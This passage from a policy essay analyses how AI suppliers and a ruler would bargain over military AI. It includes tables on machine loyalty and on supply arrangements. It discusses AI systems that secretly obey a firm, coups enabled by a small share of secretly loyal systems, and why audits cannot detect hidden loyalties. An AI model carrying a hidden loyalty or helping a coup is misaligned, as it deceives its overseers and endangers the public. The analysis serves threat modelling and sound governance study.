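| Human soldiers (3) | 5 | 4 | All three stay together |
| Machines that obey the ruler | 8 | 4 | The ruler needs nobody |
| Machines that secretly obey the firm | 5 | 7 | The firm can expel the ruler |
| Machines that obey neither (3) | 5 | 4 | Neither can rely on a deal with the machines |

When the machines secretly obey the firm, the ruler believes he has 8. He may pick a fight with the firm that he would have avoided if he had known.

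Machines can decide the outcome even if they replace only part of the army. If they obey the ruler and all the remaining soldiers side with the firm, the ruler wins when the machines hold more than a third of the army's power, because he then has more than 6 of the total of 12. If the machines secretly obey the firm and the soldiers side with the ruler, the firm wins only when the machines hold more than two-thirds. But if the soldiers stay in their barracks, the firm also needs just over a third, since it then has more than the ruler's 5.

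Soldiers often stay out of coups. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson suggested that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

A ruler with a power of 8 could expel the firm, but he would gain only if the expulsion destroyed less than the firm's share, a third of the total. If nobody else could improve the machines, the expulsion might destroy more than that. The firm would then survive as a junior partner, with no power to stop him on other matters.

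### One delivery or a stream of updates?

How much the ruler would lose depends on whether he has a finished model that runs on his own computers or needs regular improvements from the people who built it, and on whether he has one supplier or several. The table assumes that the supplier has not built a secret loyalty into the AI.

| Supply | Who would probably dominate | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
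| Finished models from several firms | The ruler | He drops a firm and his systems keep working |
| A finished model from one firm | The firm before delivery, the ruler afterwards | His own staff run the system for years, and he ignores the firm's objections |
| Updates from several firms | The ruler, unless the firms act together | When one firm refuses a demand, a rival takes the work |
| Updates from one firm | Neither, or the firm if its staff and chips are beyond his reach | He gives up something important after the firm delays an update |

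A ruler who has finished models from several firms can compare them and discard the ones he dislikes. Any firm that wants to restrain him has to do so before it hands over the weights.

A single firm can ask for a lot before it delivers a model, but the commitment problem applies to whatever the ruler promises in return. Once he has the model, the firm's best protection is that it will become outdated and he will need a newer one. This gives the firm little protection if he mainly wants the model for a task that doesn't change much, such as recognising faces.

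The Pentagon's position is closest to that of a buyer getting regular updates from several firms. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted more than one model mainly because the leader in AI changes every month or even every week. Buying from several firms protects the Pentagon from falling behind and makes every supplier replaceable. The firms could restrain the government only by acting together, and each would be tempted to take the contract of any firm that refused.

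Several contractors may also depend on one developer without the ruler realising it. Forethought warns that if they all use AI from the same project to design their weapons, that project could tamper with all the weapons. The ruler would have to check who made the underlying models as well as who holds the contracts.

When a single firm provides updates, its relationship with the ruler comes closest to what David Kang called mutual hostages, because the firm can stop improving the system and the ruler can arrest its owner. The location of the firm's people and machines matters most. If they are in the ruler's country, he can probably keep them working long enough to find a replacement. If they are abroad, the firm may be able to refuse him, but he is then also exposed to the government of the country where it operates. In June 2026, for example, businesses and government users in allied countries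 lost Anthropic's models because of an order from Washington.

The important sign in the last row of the table is a concession in which the ruler gives up something he cares about, such as a prosecution or a planned law. Large contracts and friendly speeches would prove little, since junior partners get those too. Outsiders might never learn of a concession made in private.

None of these signs would reveal a secret loyalty, because the machines would behave normally until someone gave the order. The ruler would need independent experts with access to the weights, training data and code, or another developer's AI to watch the first. Forethought argues that he would have neither if one supplier were far ahead of the rest. The supplier would understand hidden loyalties better than any auditor, and the AI helping with the audit might itself be disloyal.

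Buying from several independent developers is therefore the obvious precaution for a ruler worried about his business allies. A firm planning a coup would have to corrupt its rivals' systems as well as its own, or hope that they did not intervene. Using several developers does much less to protect anyone from the ruler, who can make obedience to himself a condition of every contract. Each firm would know that a competitor was ready to accept those terms.
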